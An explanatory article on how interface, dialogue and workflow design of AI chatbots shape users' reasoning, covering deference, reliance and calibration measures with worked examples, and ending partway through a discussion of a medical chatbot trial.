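# Designing human-AI interaction to shape the quality of user reasoning

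## What it means to reason well with an AI system

Human-AI interaction design determines how a person receives help from an AI system: when an answer appears, whether the system asks or tells, whether it agrees or objects, and which steps of a task the person does. The systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting how it continues. These design choices affect reasoning quality, which is how well a person gathers, weighs and draws conclusions from reasons, as distinct from whether the final answer is correct. Researchers can score a system's output without involving users (output evaluation) or measure what people conclude, do or learn when they use the system (evaluation with users), and the two methods can give quite different results.

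Suppose Ruth, a lab technician, asks a chatbot whether to leave her hospital job for a start-up. It recommends the start-up because the salary is a fifth higher and the company has enough money for two more years. Suppose also that the move really is the better choice. If Ruth accepts the recommendation because it reads well, her belief is correct, but she cannot answer when her brother asks what happens after the two years. If she looks into the funding, compares the two pensions and works out how long her savings would last, she may reach the same decision with reasons she can give. But if her hospital pension vests in four months, which she never mentioned in the chat, and leaving today would cost her more than the raise brings in, she would be confident and wrong to accept the same reply. A grader who reads only the transcript cannot tell these outcomes apart, because the tran­script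 is the same in each.

A design might improve a person's answer, the reasoning behind it, their understanding of the subject, or their ability to reason about such things later without help. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical graduate student who has a language model draft the argument of a review article. The text is fluent and scores well, but she struggles to defend it when asked. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, completed by only 67 people, in which participants discussed the truth of news items with a persuasive AI system. Their accuracy rose at once, but four weeks later their accuracy without the system had declined, mainly on fake items. Conversely, Ruth might weigh everything carefully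 and still choose badly because the start-up lied about its funding.

Plato's *Meno* gives a reason to care about understanding even when a belief is correct. In the passage that *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* quotes, Socrates says that true opinions do only good while they last, but that they escape from the mind until a person ties them down with an account of why they are true. Gordon, a philosopher writing on the shift from knowledge to understanding, notes that several philosophers regard understanding as an achievement, a success that mainly reflects the person's own ability, and deny that knowing a fact has to be one. A practical test of understanding is whether someone can use what they know to infer and predict. For example, someone could ask Ruth whether she would still go if the start-up had money for only six months. If all she has is the recommendation, she has to go back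 and put the question to the AI system.

### Epistemic agency

Epistemic agency is a person's capacity to form, check and take responsibility for their own beliefs. Philosophers still disagree about its scope. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which people reflect on and revise their own beliefs, from a broad sense that also includes changing what others know or how a community judges evidence. The narrow sense matters most for someone deciding what to believe while using a chatbot.

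System designers have begun to borrow an account of reasoning from Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard. Larson's *Responsibility to Reflect* sets out its central rule, which Elgin models on Kant's ethics. The rule is that people should reason only from beliefs and principles they could defend and endorse among their equals as knowers. Beliefs are "heteronomous" when a person has absorbed them from their surroundings without reflection and so cannot give reasons for them. Larson's example is Theodore, who tells his friends that dogs can grow over twenty feet tall, because he has read a book about Clifford the Big Red Dog. Theodore does have a reason, which is that a source he trusts says so, but his friends object that it is the wrong kind of source for facts about dogs.

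That detail leaves plenty of room for relying on others. A New Books Network notice of Elgin's *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) describes her as holding that autonomy and dependence on others strengthen each other, because people use shared standards to correct themselves and help to maintain those standards in turn. Churina and colleagues read her more strictly. On their reading, a person must be the causal source of their own epistemic acts, so even a system that hands over a verified conclusion has replaced the user's agency. Applied strictly, that would seem to count most visits to a doctor as a loss of agency. Larson's version is more workable, because a patient can explain why this doctor deserves trust on this question and defend that explanation to anyone who asks.

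Agency takes more than the freedom to accept or reject an output, since a user can freely choose to accept everything. Kuhn and colleagues compare two journal reviewers. One reconstructs the argument and looks for gaps, while the other checks that the paper sounds plausible. Both have the power to reject the paper, but only the first exercises epistemic agency. Citing Brod, Kuhn and colleagues add that interfaces, habits and the appeal of efficiency shape a person's choices before the person makes them. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) turn this into a design requirement. Besides "accept" and "reject" buttons, users need support in comparing claims with evidence, revising what the system wrote, asking for other interpretations, and giving reasons for accepting a claim, rejecting it, or suspending judgment when they do not know enough.

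### Handing over the work

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside tool. For example, people can write a shopping list instead of remembering what to buy, or have a chatbot make a plan or build an argument. Kuhn and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for handing over the thinking that learning consists of. They call delegating routine work "outsourcing" and see little harm in it. The decision to offload depends on metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, which includes judging how much one knows. People weigh their own ability against the effort a task will take, usually without deliberate thought. If Ruth overestimates how well she understands pensions, she may not ask the question she most needs answered.

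AI output can distort this judgment. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation of the evidence, so users feel they have an answer without having judged it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, adds that an explanation always comes with the answer, so users still feel they understand. But they may lose the ability to audit the claims because the origin of those claims is hidden or missing.

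Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning from Quattrociocchi and colleagues but dispute the diagnosis. They object that it finds a bare language model inferior by comparing it with a person who has the benefit of training, instruments and institutions. People have always reasoned with outside aids. Kuhn and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in which no single member of a ship's crew knows where the vessel is, and the crew work out its position together from charts, instruments and several people's reports. If that is right, offloading is not a fault in itself. It matters which operation the person hands over and whether anyone can still check the result.

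Psychologists often explain the failure to check with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the idea famous. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but a little arithmetic shows that it costs five. On this account, a polished AI answer has much the same effect as that first thought. It comes early and feels right, so the user never starts the slow thinking needed to check it.

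The main criticism of the theory is that fast and slow thinking aren't two distinct kinds. Critics such as David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that speed, lack of awareness, lack of control and lack of effort often don't occur together. A practised driver, for example, changes gear quickly and with little effort, but does so on purpose. Slow thinking isn't reliably better either, since people can use it to find excuses for their first answer. Defenders of the theory, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, have narrowed it to the claim that some thinking makes demands on working memory and some does not. Designers therefore can't assume that a pause will improve users' reasoning. It gives users time to check an answer, but only an experiment can show whether they use it that way.

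### When deferring is good reasoning

Independent thought is not always the goal. As Marchal and colleagues point out, nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the expertise of others. Asking someone who knows is often a better way to find the truth than thinking a question through alone.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues against preemptionism, the strongest version of the case for deferring to AI. Preemptionists hold that if a source reliably outperforms you, your best chance of being right is to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own evidence risks lowering your accuracy. Their argument rests on the source's track record.

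Some arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI system is right on 90 and the person alone would be right on 60. The person cannot tell which of the AI answers are bad, and the two make their mistakes independently. The questions then divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 54 | 36 |
| **AI wrong** | 6 | 4 |

Always deferring to the AI scores 90. If the person instead follows the AI on a share *p* of the questions, picked without any information about where it errs, and answers the rest alone, the expected accuracy is 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.3*p*. This is highest when *p* is 1, and deferring on half the questions scores 75. Overriding the AI only when the person disagrees doesn't help either, because the AI is right on 36 of the 42 questions where they disagree.

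The person's own opinion is still useful. When the person and the AI agree, they are right in 54 of 58 cases (93%). When they disagree, the AI is right 86% of the time. Someone who weighs both opinions will therefore give the same answers as someone who defers to the AI, but will be better calibrated, meaning their confidence will more closely match how often they are right.

All of this assumes that the person cannot spot the bad answers. Suppose instead that she recognises 5 of the AI's 10 errors. On yes-or-no questions, she can correct a wrong answer by reversing it, so she scores 95. But she loses a point for each good answer she reverses by mistake, and five such mistakes among the 90 good answers cancel the gain. Scrutiny raises her score only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong, and the better the system, the harder that is to achieve. People can do it, at least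 in some settings. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

Whether to follow an AI's advice depends on the stakes as well as its accuracy, even when nobody can spot an error. Suppose an AI identifies a wild mushroom as edible and is right about such identifications 90% of the time, and that a good meal counts as a gain of 1 and a poisoning as a loss of 20. Eating the mushroom has an expected value of 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, while leaving it alone scores zero. At that accuracy, following the advice stops being worthwhile once the loss from an error is more than nine times the gain from a correct answer. The AI may well be the best judge available, but the sensible response is still to suspend judgment or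 have the mushroom checked. Cabitza and Colombo recommend deliberate friction where errors are serious, but not permanent distrust, which would make the system unusable.

It also matters whether the person will need the skill later. Suppose they answer a second hundred questions after losing access to the AI. Someone who deferred throughout scores 90 on the first set and, having learned nothing, 60 on the second. Someone who worked through the first set with corrections might score 70 and then 85. (These last figures are invented, and whether real learners gain that much would have to be tested.) Deferring scores 20 points higher on the first set but 5 points lower over both. A person who will never face the second set should therefore defer, but a medical student probably shouldn't. Kuhn and colleagues also worry that people who seldom reason for themselves may lose the ability to judge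 when to rely on AI. That would weaken the error-spotting that good deference depends on.

Lange rejects preemptionism, chiefly because AI systems show few outward signs of failure. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, but an opaque system with a good record can look infallible, and users may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. He argues for a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's output is one weighty reason alongside the user's own. Under his rule, users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference when the question falls outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly did not consider.

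In ordinary cases, then, Lange's user does what the preemptionist does. The two views differ in exceptional cases, which only a person who keeps considering their own reasons will notice. Ruth's pension is evidence that the chatbot lacked. Lange's last exception already covers her case, but she needed something to remind her that the pension mattered.

### Three levels of design

That reminder could come from the interface, the dialogue or the workflow.

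The interface determines what the user sees and when. Cabitza and Colombo imagine a clinician using a general-purpose language model, first on its own and then inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, separates them visually from the model's own synthesis, and shows where sources conflict. Although the model may be the same, only the second setup lets the clinician trace a claim to its source instead of taking it on trust. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that citations alone are not enough, because users must be able to work out whether a source supports the specific claim, how strongly it does so, and how to challenge the output if it does not.

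Dialogue concerns whether the system asks or tells, how sure it sounds, and what it does when the user objects. Before recommending anything, Ruth's chatbot could have asked what she would give up by leaving now. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that assistants can learn, through simulated conversations, to ask real users clarifying questions like this. It also suggests that such exchanges might lead people to examine what they want before they accept a response. This is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with cognitive forcing, which uses steps that make people think before they accept advice.

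Workflow sets the order of the steps and who does them. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to know why a projectile flies farthest when launched at 45 degrees. Before opening the chatbot, she commits to a prediction and a rationale, perhaps that 45 degrees balances upward and forward speed. She then asks for a derivation of the range equation and compares it with her own account, which had missed that the range depends on sin(2θ), where θ is the launch angle. She sketches the curve, finds its peak and writes the explanation in her own words. If she had asked for the answer first, she could have read the same derivation with no prediction to test against it. The sequence takes her longer, and whether designers may require that extra time is a separate question. The sequence is still a theoretical proposal, and Kuhn and colleagues suggest testing it by taking the AI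 away and seeing what the student can do.

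## How researchers measure the quality of reasoning

Researchers test what a person can do alone by taking the AI away. To study people while they use the AI, researchers score their answers, count how often they follow advice, ask how sure they are, let them decline to answer, grade their arguments, record what they do and ask them about it afterwards. Benchmarks and simulated users cannot provide these measurements because they involve no person whose reasoning could improve or worsen.

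An invented experiment makes the measures easier to compare. Trainees at a bank each check 100 payments and decide whether each one is fraudulent. They write down a first answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. One group sees a bare verdict. The other sees the same verdict with the evidence for and against it. In both groups the advice is right on 70 payments and a typical trainee's first answer is right on 60, divided like this:

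| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 42 | 28 |
| **AI wrong** | 18 | 12 |

Suppose nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Then 42 answers stay right, 12 stay wrong, and the groups can differ only on the 46 payments where trainee and AI disagree. The verdict group switches to the AI's answer on 21 of the 28 payments where the AI is right and 9 of the 18 where it is wrong. The evidence group switches on 14 of the 28 and 2 of the 18. Both groups finish with 72 right answers (42 + 21 + 9 for the verdict group and 42 + 14 + 16 for the evidence group).

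### Accuracy and reliance

Final accuracy is the most common measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and 16 of them reported final accuracy. It may matter most to the bank, and the score of 72 is higher than the trainee (60) or the AI (70) achieved alone. But final accuracy hides a large difference in behaviour. Bad advice led the verdict group to abandon nine right answers and the evidence group only two.

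Reliance measures pick this up. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The verdict group scores 75% on relative AI reliance and 50% on relative self-reliance. The evidence group scores 50% and 89%. Both ratios leave out payments where the AI confirmed the trainee's first answer, because when all the answers match, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

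Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Neither has a standard formula. Many researchers count every case in which the final answer matches wrong advice. By that measure, the verdict group overrelied on 21 of 30 payments, or 70%, including 12 that the trainees had already got wrong before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only right answers that people gave up, which gives 9 of 18 right first answers, or 50%. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same nine by all 46 disagreements with the advice, which gives 20%. Underreliance rates vary in the same way. The verdict group rejected right advice seven times, which is 10% of all right advice but 25% of the right advice that contradicted a first answer. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing overreliance rates from two experiments.

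For numerical estimates, researchers often use weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If someone values a house at $300,000, the AI suggests $340,000 and she settles on $330,000, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Zero means she ignored the advice and one means she adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it doesn't measure who was right. The weight would still be 0.75 if the house sold for $300,000 and the advice had made her estimate worse. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone split the difference or that half the people copied the AI and half ignored it. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the weight on each disagreement is 1 if the person switches and 0 if not, so the average is the share of disagreements in which people switched.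 This share was 30 of 46 (65%) in the verdict group and 16 of 46 (35%) in the evidence group.

### Telling good advice from bad

Overreliance may fall only because people distrust the AI. A trainee who ignored the AI completely would score 100% on relative self-reliance but get only 60 payments right. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem with a system they built to critique people's own arguments about house prices. The system reduced overreliance compared with more traditional AI support, but it may have increased underreliance, and people found it more demanding.

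A simple check compares how often people switch to the AI's advice when it is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. The verdict group switches to right advice 75% of the time and to wrong advice 50% of the time, a gap of 25 points. The evidence group's rates are 50% and 11%, a gap of 39 points. So the evidence group is both more sceptical and better at telling right advice from wrong. If the gap were zero, people's switching would show no ability to tell when the AI was wrong.

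The check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave some of them explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. Without explanations, people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time, so they hardly told the two apart and mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues reported the first figure as 72% relative self-reliance and took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, a gap of 8 points instead of less than 2. That may be a real improvement, though the rise in switching to right advice (relative AI reliance) only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance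 (*p* = 0.05).

Explanations do not always help in this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people became more likely to follow right and wrong advice by about the same amount. When most of the advice is right, a combined score rises whenever people follow more of it, even if they are no better at judging it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the ratios moved in opposite directions. People who saw explanations containing examples accepted more right corrections than people who saw only the features behind the AI's verdict, but they kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

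Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer. They then calculate the score an ideal decision-maker could achieve, first with no restriction and then while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. They call the shortfall from following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the shortfall from following it on the wrong cases "discrimination loss".

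In the bank example, someone who always picked the right side of a disagreement would score 42 + 46, or 88. Both groups fall 16 points short of that. The verdict group switched 30 times. The best possible score with 30 switches is 86, from accepting all 28 good corrections and two bad ones, so the group lost 2 points by switching too often and 14 by switching on the wrong payments. The evidence group switched only 16 times, so its best possible score was 42 + 16 + 18, or 76. It lost 12 points by switching too rarely and only 4 by switching on the wrong payments. Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that combining person and AI could add to the score of the better one alone, here 88 − 70 = 18 points. Scoring 88 requires always knowing who is right, so it is an upper limit that real trainees could not be expected to reach.

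The right remedy depends on whether people follow an AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little, while information about which kinds of question it gets wrong might have helped more.

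### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person can follow wrong advice without reasoning badly, because deferring to a usually reliable source is often sensible. If the AI in an experiment is nearly always right, researchers rarely see how people respond to its errors, but if they add more errors, they may penalise people for reasonably expecting it to be right.

Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review model was 86% accurate, but they selected the 16 test reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. They gave participants a general idea of how the AI worked, but no accuracy figures. Suppose a participant had known the 86% figure and knew that she was right 55% of the time by herself. If her mistakes and the AI's were independent, the AI would be right in a disagreement with probability

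(0.86 × 0.45) ÷ (0.86 × 0.45 + 0.14 × 0.55) = 0.83

She should switch to the AI's answer almost every time. But if she always followed the AI on these 16 reviews, she would get exactly eight right, slightly fewer than she could expect alone, so a policy that is sound for the model would score poorly on this test.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that their chosen language model almost always got wrong. They argue that people who followed such bad advice were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but participants could act only on what they could know about it, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films might reasonably have expected better. The design isolates what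 happens when a wrong answer is available. It cannot show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not claim that it does.

A fairer test would tell people how often the advice is right and then give correct advice at that rate. At 86% accuracy, though, 16 reviews would contain only about two pieces of wrong advice, so each person would have to judge many more reviews, or the experiment would need many more people.

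Asking for a first answer can also change how much people rely on the AI. The reliance ratios require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps. But having to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and it gives people a position to defend. People who paste a question into a chatbot face neither influence, so experiments may underestimate how much they rely on it. Answering first does not always have a clear effect. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. There was no clear difference in accuracy between those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's assessment and those who saw it straight away. Researchers can check their own procedure in the same way, by having one group skip the first answer and comparing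 how often each group's final answers match the AI's.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

To measure calibration, researchers need people to state their confidence as a probability. Schemmer and colleagues used a seven-point scale, which can show whether confidence rises or falls but not whether it is too high. A rating of 5, for example, doesn't correspond to any specific percentage of correct answers.

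The simplest way to calculate overconfidence is to subtract accuracy from mean confidence. Suppose the verdict group is 90% sure of every final answer but gets 72% right. Its overconfidence is 18 points. The evidence group is 80% sure when the AI agreed with the first answer and 65% sure when it disagreed. Its confidence averages 73%, which gives a gap of one point.

An average can come out right by accident, though, with too much confidence on some answers and too little on others. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, avoids this by scoring each answer separately:

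Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, *f* is the stated probability of being right, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. For the verdict group, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the score is (72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.234. The evidence group scores 0.198. Someone who claimed to be 72% sure of every answer would have no gap between confidence and accuracy, and a Brier score of 0.202. The evidence group does only slightly better than that, so its confidence is about right overall but barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

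| | Verdict group | Evidence group |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 89% |
| Switches to the AI when they disagree | 65% | 35% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +18 points | +1 point |
| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.198 |

Forcing people to answer every question prevents them from suspending judgment, which can be good reasoning. Suppose the bank awards a point for each right answer, deducts three for each wrong one and gives nothing for referring a payment to a supervisor. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. If the evidence group answers everything, it gets 72 right and 28 wrong, for a score of −12. If it refers all 46 disagreements, where it is right only 65% of the time, it gets 42 right and 12 wrong, and its score rises to +6.

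The share of questions people decline to answer means little unless the downsides of declining are considered. A bank trainee who declined every question would make no mistakes but would be no use to the bank. Researchers also need to report accuracy on the questions people answered. Ideally, they would then ask for a best guess on each declined question, to see whether people declined the ones they would have gotten wrong.

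Asking about confidence may affect how often people decline to answer, too. In Marcoccia and colleagues' first two studies, participants declined 36% and 44% of the questions when they had no AI and no money at stake. In the next study, which also asked for confidence after each response, they declined 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question encouraged guessing, so they dropped it, and the rate rose to 32%. The comparison is suggestive at best because these were separate studies. Still, researchers who want to measure both confidence and suspension should probably measure only one of them in some participants.

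### Written arguments and records of the process

Many questions that people bring to chatbots have no known right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that most reliance measures come from tasks where people accept or reject advice and the right answer is known, and that these measures fit the open-ended output of language models badly. Researchers can't calculate relative self-reliance for Ruth's choice between the hospital and the start-up, but graders can assess her argument for it.

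Tian and colleagues' system looks for three kinds of flaw in a person's argument, and graders could do the same: incompleteness, unreliability and conflict. Ruth's argument is incomplete if she leaves out her pension. It is unreliable if her only evidence of the start-up's funding is its own job advertisement. It contains a conflict if she says that security matters most to her and then chooses the employer that could run out of money in two years. At least two people should grade each argument without knowing which design its writer used, and researchers should report how much the graders agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two graders agree on 80% of arguments and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

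Graders can agree with each other and still reward qualities other than good reasoning. Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT, found that longer essays consistently got higher marks among human-graded sample answers for the SAT, the American college admission test. He and a group of students later wrote a program that produced grammatical nonsense, and automated essay graders gave the nonsense high scores. A chatbot can add length and polish to any argument, so a group that uses one may get better marks without having reasoned better, whether the grader is a person or an AI. To guard against this, researchers can reduce each argument to a plain list of claims and reasons before grading it. They can also question the writers afterwards without the chatbot, which helps establish whether the argument was theirs or the chatbot's.

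Process records show some of what happened before the final answer. A chat log can show whether Ruth asked a follow-up question, mentioned her pension or copied the first reply into her resignation letter. But it leaves out her phone call to her brother, and it can make a careful user look careless. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that someone who uses AI output unedited may have judged it carefully and decided that it needed no changes.

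The time people spend on a task is hard to interpret. Someone who takes two extra minutes might be checking the AI's reply, confused or taking a break, and longer replies take longer to read. Think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, give a closer view of reasoning. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did most to establish the method, distinguished between voicing thoughts as they occur, which mainly slows people down, and explaining or justifying them, which can change how people solve the problem. If a researcher keeps asking people why they trusted a reply, the questions may therefore make them scrutinize it more than they otherwise would.

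### Tests without the AI

Suppose both groups of trainees now take an unassisted test on 100 new payments. The verdict group gets 61 right and the evidence group 67, compared with 60 before training. A third group, which practised on the original payments without AI, gets 70 right. The evidence group improved, but less than it would have from ordinary practice. Without the third group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of making 100 decisions.

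The choice of test questions also matters. Churina and colleagues, who study AI-assisted news checking, retested people after ten days on some claims they had already checked and others they had never seen. The repeated claims test whether a correction lasted, and the new ones test whether people learned a way of checking that they can reuse. People also tend to find a statement more believable after seeing it before, whether or not it is true, so a retest using only old claims would mix the effect of familiarity with anything people had learned.

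An immediate test may pick up what people still have in mind from the session, while a delayed one shows what lasts. However, some participants do not return for the delayed test, and those who do may be the keener ones. Neither test measures the skill of working with an AI. Trainees might become very good at spotting the AI's typical errors without getting better at judging payments on their own.

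Researchers can also bias these tests by excluding participants for poor performance. Imagine two equal groups of 100, each with 70 strong members who would score 80% on the final test and 30 weak members who would score 40%. The AI has no lasting effect on anyone. To remove people who are not trying, the researchers drop everyone who does badly in the practice round. The AI group has the AI's answers during practice, so everyone passes. In the other group, all 30 weak members fail. The AI group then averages 68% on the final test and the other group 80%, so the AI appears to have lowered scores by 12 points. Researchers can avoid this by excluding people only for what they did before the groups were formed, or by analysing everyone. One experiment on fractions is also harder to interpret because of a faulty exclusion rule.

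### What people report about themselves

Questionnaires are easy to administer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some self-reported measure, such as trust or mental effort. But how people say they treat an AI is only a rough guide to what they do with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reports were therefore related to behaviour, but they accounted for only about 18% of its variation, which is far too little for them to replace a record of what people did.

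Lee and colleagues' survey is a good example of what self-reports can offer. It covered 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 real tasks. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically, and rated on a five-point scale whether the AI had made six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, more or less effortful. They also rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They reported critical thinking in 555 of the tasks (59%) and generally said that it took less effort with AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI for a task were less likely to report critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves were more likely to.

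The survey covers a wider range of real work than any laboratory experiment could, and it shows what workers count as critical thinking. For many, it meant making sure the output was good enough. One teacher asked for a picture about hand washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers and changed her prompt. That check was sensible, but it is very different from weighing the reasons for and against a belief. Lee and colleagues are careful to say that they measured the perceived "enaction" of critical thinking, meaning actions that signal it, because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. They also gave participants examples of critical thinking before the survey, which made the question clearer but may have prompted some of the answers.

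The survey cannot establish that AI made anyone think less well. Nobody scored the work, and the workers had to compare their effort with how much they remembered or imagined the task taking without AI. Less effort can also be a gain if the AI took over something tedious. The link with confidence does not show that trusting the AI causes people to stop thinking, because workers may trust it most with routine emails, which need little thought anyway. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to change people's confidence at random, for example by showing some of them the AI's past mistakes, and then measure how well they caught new ones.

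Some questionnaires measure a person's traits rather than what they did. Need for Cognition, which the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982, measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People rate how well statements describe them, such as that they prefer complex problems to simple ones. The scale doesn't measure how well they think, and a high score isn't evidence that a design worked. Researchers use it to see which people a design helps. If the evidence screen raised accuracy by ten points among trainees who enjoy effortful thinking and lowered it by ten among an equal number who don't, a bank that looked only at the average effect would see zero and conclude that the screen made no difference.

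## A medical trial: accurate models, inaccurate users

Chatbots can score well on medical questions and still fail to help the people who consult them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

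Participants played the patient in written scenarios that described their symptoms, daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details. They then chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to their choice. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed one or two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used.

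Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

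The models were therefore accurate about conditions but much less so about what to do. Part of the 60-point gap on conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong conditions were not penalized, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed four or five would have had an advantage. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, which makes it a cleaner comparison. The gap on that question was at least 12 points, but for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant.

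### Where the right answers were lost

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues checked which conditions came up in each conversation.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per user's final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

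Accuracy fell first because users left out information the chatbot needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 randomly chosen conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

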